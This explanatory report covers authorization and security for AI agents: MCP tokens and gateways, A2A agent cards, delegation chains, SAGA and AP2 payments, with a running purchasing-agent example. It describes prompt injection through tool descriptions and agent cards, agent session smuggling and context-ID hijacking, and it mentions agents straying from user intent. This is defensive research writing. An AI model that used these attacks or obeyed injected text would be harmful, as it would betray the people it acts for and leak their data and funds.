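Some companies keep credentials away from agents by using a proxy, a program that attaches the credential to each outgoing request. The agent can't leak a credential it never receives, but this partial measure can move the problem to the proxy. Thakker points out that a proxy that attaches credentials to any request is itself "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". The proxy needs its own limits, such as a list of permitted destinations.

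### Reach and use

Several critics accept all of this but argue that permissions determine only what an agent can reach, not what it does there. One reader raised this objection with NIST in a comment on the August post, adding that agents are probabilistic and that NIST cannot simply extend identity management to them. Another reader noted that even when every identity is known and every authorization is valid, an agent can still depart from what its user intended, because it can change tools or find another path after the approval. Thakker, who recommends separate identities and short-lived credentials, says his credential controls do not stop a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access.

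Companies tolerate the same kind of gap with human employees. An accountant with access to the payroll, for example, could look up a neighbour's salary. Desai says agents are different because an employee may recognize that a permitted action falls outside the job, but a company cannot assume that an agent will. Employees can also lose their jobs, which gives them a reason to hold back that an agent does not obviously have.

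NIST did not reply in the comment thread, but its publications contain a partial answer. The first part is to limit the agent's permissions so that little can be misused. Under a general permission to order from approved suppliers, a misled agent could buy the wrong parts, in the wrong quantity, from the wrong company. The single-order token in the illustration prevents all three errors once the manager's request and the supplier are fixed. The second part is to involve a person when the stakes are high, and the third is to keep a record that lets the company find misuse afterwards. In the concept paper, NIST also asked the public how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, which suggests that it knew of the gap from the beginning.

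The drawback of narrow permissions is that somebody has to know the details before issuing them. The manufacturer could not have written a token for $9,600 in the morning, when the only offer was $10,400. The purchasing agent settled the price itself after reading everything the supplier had sent. If the supplier's text had led it to stop bargaining at $2.50 a bearing, it would have requested a token for $10,000. The policy software would have granted the request, because the supplier was approved and the total was within the ceiling, and the manufacturer would have paid $400 more than necessary.

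The manager could prevent this by fixing the supplier and the price herself, but those are the decisions she wanted the agent to make. She could also require a second quote, to check whether $2.50 was a poor price without bargaining herself. Neither measure has much to do with identity. The tenets would still limit her loss. If the policy software checks both the amount and the account, the misled agent could not spend more than $10,000 or send the money to an account that the manufacturer had not approved.

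## The Model Context Protocol: connecting agents to business systems

An agent with a single-order token still needs to send the order in a form the order system accepts. Many companies use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this. Anthropic published it as an open standard in November 2024 and later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. A company that puts an MCP server in front of its order system can connect any agent that supports the protocol without writing new software for each one.

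As of late November 2026, the latest specification listed by the Model Context Protocol project was version 2026-07-28, named after its release date. In the release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, though such counts usually include repeated automatic downloads.

### Host, client, server and tool

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three components:

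- The host is the application that runs the agent. It manages the conversation with the AI model, controls the connections and enforces the user's consent.
- A client is a part of the host that communicates with exactly one server. A host connected to five servers has five clients.
- A server is a program that gives the agent access to something else, such as a database or a set of files. It can run on the user's own computer or on another company's machines.

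A tool is one operation that a server offers, such as looking up a part number or creating an order.

Under the design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the conversation and gives each server only what it needs. If the purchasing agent connects to both the manufacturer's order system and a supplier's catalogue, the supplier's server receives nothing from the order system unless the host sends it.

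### Placing one order

In the illustration, the purchasing agent has agreed to buy 4,000 bearings at $2.40 and now has to enter the order. With the messages in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), this would work as follows:

1. Discovery. The client requests the server's list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that specifies the inputs. One tool, `create_order`, needs a supplier number, a part number, a quantity and a price. The server may leave out tools that the agent's token does not permit.
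2. Selection. The host gives the descriptions to the model along with the manager's request. The model picks `create_order` and fills in the inputs.
3. Call. The client sends the tool's name and the inputs to the server.
4. Check. The server validates the inputs and the agent's permission. If it needs something else, such as a confirmation from the manager, it returns a request for it, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.
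5. Result. The server creates the order and returns its number, which the host passes to the model. If the order fails, for example because the delivery date is in the past, the server returns an explanation so that the model can correct the mistake and try again.

If the connection fails after the server creates the order but before the client receives the result, the client may send the call again and create a second order. The US National Security Agency's information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that the protocol does not ensure that repeating a call has no further effect. The manufacturer could end up with 8,000 bearings for $19,200, and a policy check with a limit of $10,000 per order would allow both orders. A single-order token would prevent this if the order system records its use, as would a unique purchase reference that the system accepts only once.

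The July version also removed sessions, so a server no longer keeps a client's state between calls. If the agent builds an order over several calls, the server gives it an identifier for the draft, and the agent sends the identifier back each time. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, this identifier only names the draft and, unlike one of Hardy's capabilities, does not grant permission to use it, so the order system should check on every call that the caller may use that draft. On a server without authentication, anyone who obtains the identifier can change the order.

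### How the client gets a token

Authorization is optional in MCP. A server on the user's own computer takes its credentials from the local environment. For servers that clients reach over the web, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out a sequence based on OAuth:

1. Refusal. The client sends a request without a token. The server rejects it and replies with the address of a file that explains how to get access. The reply should also specify the scope that the client needs.
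2. Finding the authorization server. The file identifies the authorization server, which is the service that issues tokens for this MCP server. The client fetches that service's own description and records its identity.
3. Identifying the client. The preferred method is for the client to give a web address where the authorization server can read the client's name and details. The July version deprecates an older method, dynamic registration, in which clients register themselves automatically.
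4. Consent. The client opens the authorization server's page in the manager's browser, and she logs in and approves the access. The client's request names the one MCP server for which it wants a token.
5. Return. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code. If the reply includes the sender's identity, the client compares it with the one it recorded earlier. This stops a malicious authorization server from tricking the client into handing over an honest one's code.
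6. Exchange. The client trades the code for an access token. It names the MCP server again and presents a secret that it created before opening the browser, so that someone who has intercepted only the code cannot use it.
7. Use. The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server must check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server.

Naming one server is meant to set the token's audience, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), this works only if the authorization server supports it. An authorization server that ignores the name could issue a token that several services would accept, so the MCP server has to check the token's audience itself.

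The rules on scope are looser. If the server's first reply does not specify a scope, the client requests every scope the server lists, because a general-purpose client cannot determine which ones it needs. If the server's developer lists every scope from the start, the agent will probably get a much broader token than it needs. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore recommends that servers start with a minimal set of scopes and require more when an agent first tries something riskier. For example, the order system could let the agent look up orders with its first token, then send the manager back to the consent page when the agent first tries to create an order.

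### Why a server must not pass a token on

An MCP server often relies on other services. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 81 of the 119 servers they tested in depth used delegated authorization to reach an outside platform or service. For example, the order system's server might book a delivery with a freight company. To do this, the server has to become a client of the freight company and get a separate token from the company's authorization server, because the specification forbids forwarding the agent's token.

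If both companies accepted the same token, an intruder at the freight company could collect it and use it to place orders with the manufacturer. With separate tokens, the intruder could only make bookings. If the order system's server forwarded the agent's token, the freight company's logs could also attribute the server's requests to the agent. An agent whose token worked at the freight company could also contact it directly and bypass any limits that the order system's server applies.

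Another confused deputy attack is possible even with separate tokens. An MCP server may use a single identity to connect many clients to an outside service. Once a user has approved that identity, the service may skip its consent page the next time, so an attacker's client could benefit from an approval the user gave for a different client. The MCP server must therefore itself get the user's consent for each client before it contacts the service.

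### Company-managed authorization

Under the standard flow, every employee approves every server. In a company with 200 employees and 10 servers, that means 2,000 approvals, and the security team has no central control over any of them. An extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the login service that holds its staff accounts. Parecki (2025), in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*, proposed the following exchange:

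1. The employee logs in to the host once with her company account.
2. The client requests a signed statement from the identity provider that it can present to an MCP server's authorization server.
3. The identity provider applies the company's policy. It might issue the statement only to members of the purchasing department.
4. The authorization server validates the statement and gives the client an access token, without showing the employee a consent page.

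The company gets one place to set policy and one record of access decisions. The Model Context Protocol project adds that the extension makes it harder for an employee to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. However, the administrator approves a group's or role's access to a server, not individual orders. Losing the consent pages may not matter much, since NIST warns that people stop reading requests when they get too many.

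The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the same exchange can work between companies. A supplier could give the purchasing agent access to its catalogue based on a statement from the manufacturer's identity provider. The supplier would first have to trust that provider, so the method suits established business partners better than strangers.

InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the extension had reached stable status. Support is still patchy. Okta, where Parecki works, was the first identity provider to offer it. Atlassian, an early adopter on the server side, described its version as a private beta. Atlassian still issues its own tokens with limited scope after validating the company's statement, so the company makes only part of the decision.

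### A leak between two connected servers

In a 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, which the NSA summarizes, a user's client was connected to a trusted server for WhatsApp messages and to a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions manipulated the client into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval. A review at installation would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious server showed a harmless description at first and switched to the harmful one only after its second use.

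The WhatsApp server answered requests from a client that the user had connected, so the researchers did not have to break into it. The trust boundary between the two servers failed inside the host. The host kept the servers separate as programs but gave both sets of tool descriptions to the same model, so text from one server could direct the use of the other. MCP's isolation principle limits what a server can read, but not what a model does after reading a server's text. In the illustration, a supplier's catalogue server could use the same gap to reach the manufacturer's order records.

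The NSA also describes a problem with the GitHub server, whose users gave its tools blanket access to act for them in both private and public repositories. A compromised tool could therefore read private material and publish it. Narrower permissions would have contained that leak. They would have helped less in the WhatsApp case, because the user presumably wanted the trusted server to read messages.

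Tool names create a supply-chain risk because two servers can each offer a tool with the same name, such as "search". The NSA cites research in which software picked the attacker's tool over the genuine one. The specification recommends putting a server identifier in front of each tool's name. It warns against using the name a server gives itself as that identifier, since two servers may choose the same one.

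Local servers are riskier still because they are programs that people download and run with their own user privileges. A malicious one may be able to read the user's files directly, without deceiving the model. *Security Best Practices* requires any client with one-click installation to show the exact command and get approval before running it. It also recommends a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a program can use. A server that isn't malicious can also become dangerous if nobody fixes its flaws, and the NSA notes that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers.

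### What the protocol requires and what the NSA recommends

The NSA published its sheet in May 2026, mainly for national security systems and defense companies. It refers to the specification of November 2025, so its concerns about stolen session identifiers apply less directly to the July version. Its main criticism still applies, which is that security depends on careful implementation more than on the protocol. The risks it names include:

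- Access. Many implementations have no authentication, and others do not distinguish between reading, creating, changing and deleting.
- Approval. A server that a user has already approved can often gain new abilities without asking again.
- Tokens. The core specification does not manage a token's whole life, including renewal and revocation.
- Data. Implementations often pass structured data without strict checks, so it may carry hidden code or instructions.
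- Records. Many implementations log little or nothing.
- Overload. Floods of requests, or a few very complex ones, can exhaust a server.

The table compares the July specification with the NSA's recommendations.

| Subject | What the protocol requires | What it recommends or leaves open | What the NSA recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A server that uses authorization accepts only tokens issued for it | Whether to use authorization at all | Separate zones for public and sensitive data, and regular scans for servers without authentication |
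| Tokens and messages | New refresh tokens at each renewal, for clients that cannot keep a secret | Short-lived access tokens | Signed messages with expiry times and protection against replay |
| Tool calls | Servers validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls | A person who can refuse any call | Checks on the range and context of inputs, and a sandbox for each tool |
| Tool results | Servers sanitize their outputs | Clients validate results before the model reads them | Treating every output as untrusted, even from a vetted tool |
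| Logs | No full audit log | Clients log tool use | A log of every call, with its exact parameters and the identities involved |

Even the required items depend on developers choosing to follow them. According to the project's own documentation, which the NSA quotes, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so a server whose developer ignored them could still exchange messages with any client.

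The division of duties is also awkward for dealings with outsiders. The protocol requires a server to sanitize its outputs but only recommends that the client check them. A manufacturer that runs both ends can do both, but when its agent connects to a supplier's server, the only compulsory check is done by the supplier, whose text the manufacturer needs to check. A careful manufacturer would therefore treat the client's optional checks as compulsory. The specification likewise requires clients to treat annotations, the labels that describe a tool's behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

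### What scans of deployed servers found

Zhou and colleagues ran the largest recent scan of live MCP servers' authentication. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, and sent each one an MCP greeting. They counted 7,973 as live servers. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 of these and found one that was not an MCP server.

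| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

About 70% therefore had either no credentials or static ones. Most of the open servers the team sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, which makes the 40.55% without authentication less alarming. But one was a company's server meant for internal use, and anyone who connected to it could query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

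The team also found flaws in servers that used OAuth. Each of the 119 it tested had at least one, and together they had 325. These 119 were about 5% of the OAuth servers in the scan. The team selected servers that supported dynamic registration and excluded any it could not test, including 316 behind strict company access controls, so the result probably overstates the problem for OAuth servers in general.

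*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a smaller study from July 2026. Padilla, an independent researcher, confirmed 640 servers, tested the behaviour of 414 and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Of the tested servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, compared with about 70% in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Servers without OAuth may still require an API key. The difference between the studies may be partly because they found their servers in different ways and servers open to anyone are easier to test. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the 464 servers confirmed in one run had disappeared from the next, about three days later. A server that a company chooses from a public list might therefore become unavailable within days.

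Neither scan could detect local servers, which do not accept connections from the internet, or servers inside company networks, which probably include the purchasing agent's order system. The scans also did not measure how much each server was used, so an unused demonstration counted the same as a service with a million users. From outside, a researcher can see that a server requires a token but not how much the token permits or whether anyone reads the logs. Future scans will also need new methods, because Zhou and colleagues recognized servers partly by their session identifiers and their replies to an opening greeting, and the July version removed both.

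### A gateway between agents and servers

A company can add much of what the protocol does not specify by putting a gateway between its agents and all MCP servers. The gateway is a program that receives every tool call and forwards only those the company permits. The design below combines the NSA's recommendations with features of the July version, using the pump maker as the example.

The company first sets up a registry of approved servers. Each entry lists the server's owner, version and known flaws, as the NSA advises, along with the exact tool descriptions that a reviewer has approved. The gateway connects only to servers in the registry. If a tool's description changes, the gateway blocks the tool until somebody reviews the new text. This check would have caught the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration.

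The gateway also controls which tools each agent can access. The Agentic AI Foundation gives a working example from GitHub, whose agent workflows use a read-only MCP server and a gateway with a list of permitted tools. A separate job with its own permissions handles anything that writes data. The purchasing agent could read the order system freely but send new orders through a stricter path.

A policy check then examines each call. In the July version, the tool's name also appears in a header, so the gateway can block `delete_supplier` without reading the message body. For an order, the check also needs the supplier and the total. The order system's developer can choose inputs to be copied into headers, but only if they are text, whole numbers or true-or-false values, so a price of $2.40 would have to be sent as text or as 240 cents. Reading the body is safer for an order, because the order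 system acts on what the body contains.

Isolation limits the damage when a check fails. Each local server runs in a sandbox, and a filter on outgoing connections blocks every destination the company has not approved. The company can also divide the work between two agents. The first reads suppliers' catalogues and has no access to the order system. It passes only a part number, a quantity and a price to the second, which places orders and never receives the suppliers' text.

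Finally, the gateway logs the details of every call: the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the inputs and a fingerprint of the result. The agents cannot edit this log. If 8,000 bearings arrive, the manager can find out whether the agent ordered them twice or the client repeated a call after a lost reply.

A gateway has weaknesses of its own. If it stores tokens for all the company's servers, it is as attractive a target as Drift's token store was. The ban on forwarding tokens also applies to the gateway, so it needs a separate token for each server behind it. The NSA considers security proxies designed for MCP immature and advises caution with sensitive data. A gateway also cannot reliably recognize a misleading sentence in a permitted result, and defences against such text belong mostly in the agent's design. Once a call reaches a supplier's server, the manufacturer cannot control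 what the supplier does with it.

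## The Agent2Agent protocol: agents of different organizations

The supplier's sales agent makes its own decisions, so the purchasing agent cannot operate it like a tool. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets two such agents exchange messages without revealing their reasoning, memory or tools to each other. A company can use MCP to reach its own order system and A2A to deal with a supplier's agent.

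Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation, which also maintains MCP, took A2A over on August 17, 2026 (*A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). The foundation says more than 150 organizations support A2A and reports production use in finance and supply chains, but publicly discoverable agents are still rare. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 agent cards, the files that describe A2A agents, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Such a scan would miss cards that business partners share privately.

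### From agent card to finished quote

In the illustration, the operations in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* would work as follows:

1. Finding the agent. The supplier publishes its sales agent's card at a fixed path on its website. The card gives the agent's name, skills, address and accepted login methods. The purchasing agent could also get it from a registry, or an administrator could enter the details by hand.
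2. Checking the card. If the supplier has signed the card, the purchasing agent's software verifies the signature.
3. Authenticating. The software logs in by one of the listed methods, such as OAuth or mutual TLS. The supplier may then provide an extended card with more skills, perhaps including trade discounts.
4. Sending the request. The purchasing agent sends a message asking for 4,000 bearings. The sales agent either answers directly or creates a task, a unit of work with its own identifier and status.
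5. Working. The purchasing agent can ask for the status, keep a connection open for updates or receive notifications at a web address. The sales agent can pause the task to request more information, such as a delivery date, or further authorization.
6. Finishing. The task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. Its output is called an artifact, in this case a written quote for $9,600. A finished task accepts no more messages, so a change to the quote needs a new task. The new task can share the old one's context ID, which groups tasks into one conversation.

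As with MCP, resending a message after a lost reply can start the same work twice. The specification allows agents to recognize duplicates by a message identifier but does not require them to.

To sign a card, the supplier's software puts it in a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and signs the result with a private key. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the client fetches a key set from the web and uses an identifier in the signature to find the matching public key. Signing is optional. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers must switch on signing and verification separately. AG2's *Card Signing* warns that someone who substitutes an unsigned card can send the client to a different host or remove a login requirement.

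### What a verified card proves

With a verified card, A2A can help establish who runs the sales agent, but it does not establish what the supplier has authorized the agent to do or whether its messages are safe to act on.

The signature shows that the holder of a particular key published the card and that nobody has changed it since. This identifies the supplier only if the pump maker knows the key belongs to the supplier. An impostor can sign a fake card with a new key and include an address where the client can fetch that key, and the signature will still be valid. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, from the software company API7, therefore advises operators to decide in advance which signers they accept and how they obtain the keys. The pump maker could get the supplier's key from a contact it already trusts when it opens an account.

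The agent's authority is harder to establish. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A2ABreak* that the publisher writes the list of skills and nothing in the protocol verifies it. An agent could claim a skill it lacks, receive confidential data for the task and return invented results without causing a protocol error. Even a true entry such as "sells bearings" would not show that the sales agent may accept a price as low as $2.40. A2A requires the supplier's server to check what the purchasing agent may do there, but has no equivalent check on what the sales agent may promise. Proving that a buyer has authorized a payment also requires a separate protocol. Lotfi and colleagues propose that trusted third parties sign individual skills, though they acknowledge that this would not guarantee how the agent behaves later.

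The card can carry a prompt injection, because the purchasing agent's model reads the card's descriptions before any contact with the sales agent. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list ten manipulations, including commands to the model, unsupported accuracy figures and skills that are harmless alone but dangerous together. Their filter, SECCARD, compares a card with the specification, searches it for suspicious wording and then has an AI model judge its meaning. When the team inserted attacks into real cards, the best model caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a separate set of synthetic cards, the detection rates of nine models ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%.

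At the better rates, a hypothetical batch of 1,000 cards with 10 manipulated ones would produce about 27 alarms, roughly 10 of them correct. A purchasing department could review that many by hand, since it adds new suppliers far less often than it receives emails. But the filter checks only the card, and a supplier with a harmless card can still send a harmful message. An authenticated agent can also persuade another agent to accept a bad deal without any hidden instruction.

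### Flaws that remain when everyone complies

Lotfi and colleagues carried out probably the strongest security analysis of A2A in 2026. They assumed that every party follows all the requirements in version 1.0 and turns on every optional safeguard, including signed cards. Any attack that still works is therefore due to a gap in the specification rather than careless programming.

The team used AI models to turn the specification into 929 formal statements, then built a state machine from them, a map of the 37 states an interaction can be in and the 76 transitions between them. It then searched the map for harmful sequences that no rule prevents. The search produced 17 candidates, and an automated check rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, rejected 4 and found 1 duplicate.

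Of the 15 distinct candidates that passed the automated check, 73.3% were therefore real flaws. The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines this share with the share of all real flaws that the method found. The second share must be 100% to produce that score, so the researchers must have counted only flaws among their own candidates. The score does not measure how many flaws the method missed.

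One of the two findings that Lotfi and colleagues consider most severe concerns the context ID, which identifies the conversation a task belongs to. A2A ties each task to the client that created it but has no such rule for conversations. Suppose a rival pump maker also has an account with the supplier and learns the context ID of the bearing negotiation. It could start a new task in that context and ask what price the parties last discussed, and the sales agent might answer $2.40. The rival could also add false statements that affect later offers. A supplier can prevent this by checking who owns each context, and Lotfi and colleagues want the specification to require that check.

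The researchers also found that a client can keep receiving updates after it has lost its access, and that paused tasks can wait forever because A2A sets no time limit. They built formal models of three flaws, and their proposed fix removed the problem in each model. They reported the two most severe flaws to the maintainers, whose steering committee is working with them on changes.

### Chains of delegation

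The second flaw appears when an agent delegates work. In the illustration, the manager asks the purchasing agent (A) to arrange delivery. A delegates this to a freight broker's agent (B), which delegates the booking to a trucking company's agent (C).

If G₁ is the manager's grant to A, G₂ is A's grant to B and G₃ is B's grant to C, then C should have at most the permissions that all three grants contain, G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ G₃. For spending limits, the intersection is the lowest of the three.

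| Permission | Manager to A | A to B | B to C | What C may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the delivery address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change the delivery date | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read the price of the bearings | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Book a truck | Up to $600 | Up to $400 | Up to $500 | Up to $400 |

B tried to give C access to the price and an extra $100, neither of which B had. Software that checked only the last grant would have allowed both.

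The intersection limits each chain but not the total across chains. If B hires two trucking companies at $400 each, both bookings pass the check and the manufacturer owes $800. Some party must therefore keep a running total against A's original grant. B must also keep its customers' permissions separate. If it also works for a rival pump maker, it could use one customer's permissions on the other's task, much as Hardy's compiler mixed up its two sources of authority. The OpenID Foundation calls the broader problem privilege accumulation and recommends reducing privileges at each hop.

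A2A does not carry the information needed for any of this. Each agent authenticates only its immediate caller, so C can verify that B is asking but not that the manager started the chain. Lotfi and colleagues show how a dishonest B could exploit this. When C needs a credential, it pauses its task to request authorization, and the request travels back through B and A to the manager. She sees a request from her own agent, with no indication of which company needs the credential. If she supplies it, B can keep a copy and reuse it.

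According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the specification deliberately leaves open what such an authorization covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. AGNTCY offers identity software to fill the gap. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the protocol itself should carry the chain, because every participant has to enforce it. Their argument seems stronger for dealings between companies, where one broker that ignores an optional extension would break the chain for everyone after it.

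### Tokens that carry the chain

OAuth Token Exchange, which NIST's concept paper also proposes, can record a chain of delegation. When B needs to contact C, it sends the token it received from A to an authorization server, along with proof of its own identity. The server issues a new token that names the manager as the subject and B as the current actor, with A in a nested entry. After another exchange, C would be the current actor, with B and A in nested entries. Lotfi and colleagues recommend this method together with a restricted audience and either DPoP or mutual TLS, so that B cannot reuse a credential meant for C.

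But the standard treats the earlier actors as information only. A service is supposed to base its decision on the subject, the current actor and the token's main contents. The standard also lets the authorization server set the new token's scope, and does not require that scope to be narrower than the old token's. A server could therefore issue C a token for $500 and still comply. The companies have to add the intersection rule as a policy of their own.

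Transaction Tokens, a design from the Internet Engineering Task Force's OAuth working group, protect the details of a request as it passes through one company's systems. When A's request reaches the broker, the broker's token service issues a short-lived signed token that records who made the request and what it is for, such as one truck for no more than $400. The broker's scheduling and billing programs check the token and pass it along. An intruder in the scheduling program could not raise the limit to $4,000 without invalidating the signature.

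A Transaction Token is valid only within one trust domain, a group of systems that trust the same token service. To reach the trucking company's systems, the broker has to obtain a token that the company accepts. A chain through several companies could therefore use Transaction Tokens inside each company and token exchange between them.

The exchange between companies is the difficult part, because the trucking company has to decide whether to trust the broker's authorization server and, indirectly, the manufacturer's statement about its manager. The OpenID Foundation reports that companies currently rely on improvised lists of approved partners, unsigned descriptions and keys registered by hand. Fifty companies that all dealt with one another would need 1,225 separate arrangements, but only 50 if a shared authority vouched for each member's keys. The foundation suggests its own standard,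 OpenID Federation, for this.

A federation can confirm whose key signed a token, but the companies would still have to agree on what "book a truck" permits. They may also prefer not to disclose the whole chain, because a broker that identifies either its customer or the trucking company to the other makes it easier for the two to deal directly next time.

### Agent session smuggling

In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described agent session smuggling, an attack that would work even between properly identified agents. A malicious agent covertly adds instructions to a conversation that another agent is already having with it (Underhill, 2025, *When AI Agents Go Rogue*). The attack exploited the victim's default trust in an agent it was already working with. Unit 42 did not find a flaw in A2A.

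Because the conversation has memory, a malicious agent can adapt its messages to the victim's replies and work towards its goal over an entire session. This makes the attack more dangerous than a hidden line in an invoice, which gets only one attempt. Unit 42 notes that the same problem would affect any protocol that retains recent interactions.

The company, which sells products against such attacks, proposes three checks:

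- A person approves critical actions. The pump maker's manager would still have to confirm an order or a payment, but she would not see information that leaks out during the conversation.
- The agent verifies the remote agent, for instance through a signed card. This stops impostors. It does not stop an agent whose rightful operator is dishonest, or a genuine agent that an intruder has taken over.
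- Software compares messages with the original task and flags instructions that do not belong. This would probably catch a sales agent that asked for the manufacturer's payroll.

A question about the budget is harder to catch, because budgets come up in any negotiation. The manufacturer could add a policy check that blocks outgoing messages containing its $10,000 ceiling, but the purchasing agent might write "just under five figures" instead.

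### SAGA: limits on contact between agents

A2A leaves each company to decide which agents may contact its own, and how often. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), a research architecture from Northeastern University, makes those limits part of the design. Each agent's owner writes a contact policy that specifies who may start a conversation with the agent. A central service called the Provider keeps a register of users and agents and applies the policies.

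If both companies used SAGA, the purchasing agent would reach the sales agent as follows:

1. It asks the Provider for access. The Provider checks the sales agent's contact policy and returns the sales agent's address and a one-time public key.
2. The two agents connect and check each other's certificates.
3. Each agent combines a private key of its own with a public key of the other's. By a method called Diffie-Hellman key exchange, both arrive at the same secret without sending it.
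4. The sales agent creates an access token encrypted with that secret. The token has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, and it works only for the purchasing agent.
5. The purchasing agent attaches the token to each request and deals with the sales agent directly. When the token runs out, it has to go back to the Provider for another one-time key.

The supplier's policy could allow 10 keys to any agent from the manufacturer and 15 to the purchasing agent, which would get 15 because the more specific rule applies. If each token permits 10 requests, the purchasing agent can make at most 150 requests unless the supplier extends its allowance. An attacker who took over the agent would have the same limit, and the supplier could block the agent sooner by changing the policy.

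Syros and colleagues tested eight attacks on SAGA. It blocked seven, including impersonation and the use of expired tokens or tokens issued to another agent. In the eighth, a malicious agent had a valid token and could communicate until the token expired. SAGA therefore limits how long a harmful conversation can last but does not check what the agents tell each other. The researchers suggest combining it with defences against prompt injection.

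The SAGA paper models the delay for m requests as (r + t) × ⌈m/Q⌉, where r is the round-trip time to the Provider, t is the time for the cryptographic work (7 milliseconds in the paper's tests), Q is the number of requests per token, and the brackets mean rounding up. With one agent in Asia, one in Europe and the Provider on the US west coast, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each task. This was about 0.6% of the total time for an expense report that took 28 seconds, and 0.05% for a blog post that took six minutes.

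Taking 0.165 seconds as the cost of one authorization, the formula gives the following results for 100 requests:

| Requests per token | Total delay | Requests a hijacked agent can make with a new token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 seconds | 1 |
| 10 | 1.65 seconds | 10 |
| 100 | 0.165 seconds | 100 |

A supplier could reasonably choose 10, because a delay of under two seconds hardly matters in a negotiation.

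These guarantees assume that only verified humans can register as users, that private keys stay secret, and that the Provider follows the protocol and protects its records. The Provider may still try to learn from the information it handles, and it can see which agents contact each other. A follow-up paper, *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026), considers attackers that may depart from the protocol in any way. It describes the Provider as both the registry and the engine that enforces access, so an attacker who controlled the Provider could undermine both functions.

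Syros and colleagues designed SAGA for agents on people's own devices. For two companies, the main obstacle is probably choosing a Provider. The design could support several Providers, but nobody has yet specified how they would work together. The pump maker and the supplier would therefore have to register with the same one, which would see that they do business with each other.

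## Agent payments: proving to a seller what the buyer authorized

When the purchasing agent offers $9,600 for 4,000 bearings, the supplier receives only a message from a program. The supplier needs to know whether the program is an agent it is willing to deal with, which company the agent is buying for, and whether that company approved this purchase. An online shop has even less information, because it may never have dealt with the customer. If nobody approved the purchase, the cardholder can dispute the charge, and the shop may lose the goods and the money.

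According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, today's payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to replace that click with signed records of what the buyer approved. In April 2026 it released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that 0.2 is still a pre-release version number. Researchers were still testing that version in September.

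### One order under AP2

AP2 uses signed records called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the seller what the buyer agreed to buy. A Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money how much to pay, to whom and from which card or account. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also defines a "trusted surface", a screen that shows the buyer the details and gets her approval. No language model may run this screen, and ordinary software must perform every verification.

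If the purchasing manager is present, the order for bearings goes as follows:

1. Checkout. The agent and the supplier's software put the order together. The supplier signs the checkout, which lists the part, the quantity and the total of $9,600.
2. Drafting. The agent chooses a payment method from the credential provider, for example a digital wallet, and drafts both mandates. Each includes a hash of the signed checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the checkout.
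3. Approval. The trusted surface shows the manager the contents. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
4. Payment token. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and issues a token for this purchase.
5. Order. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the supplier. The supplier checks that the hash matches the checkout it signed, and then requests payment.
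6. Payment. The supplier's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and processes the payment.
7. Receipts. The supplier signs a receipt for the order, and the processor signs one for the payment.

The Payment Mandate names the payee. If a hidden line in an email caused the agent to change the payee after step 3, the signature would no longer match. If the change came earlier, the manager would see the wrong name on the screen, though she might not notice it.

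The "buyer's signature" can come from the manager or from the company that provides her agent. In the first model, she has a digital credential from an issuer the supplier trusts, and the trusted surface signs with her key. In the second, the provider signs with its own key and vouches that she approved. The second model is simpler, but each seller has to decide which agent providers to trust. AP2 requires the provider to keep its signing key out of the agent's reach. Anyone who stole the key could probably forge approvals from all of the provider's customers, so it needs at least as much protection as Drift's token store did.

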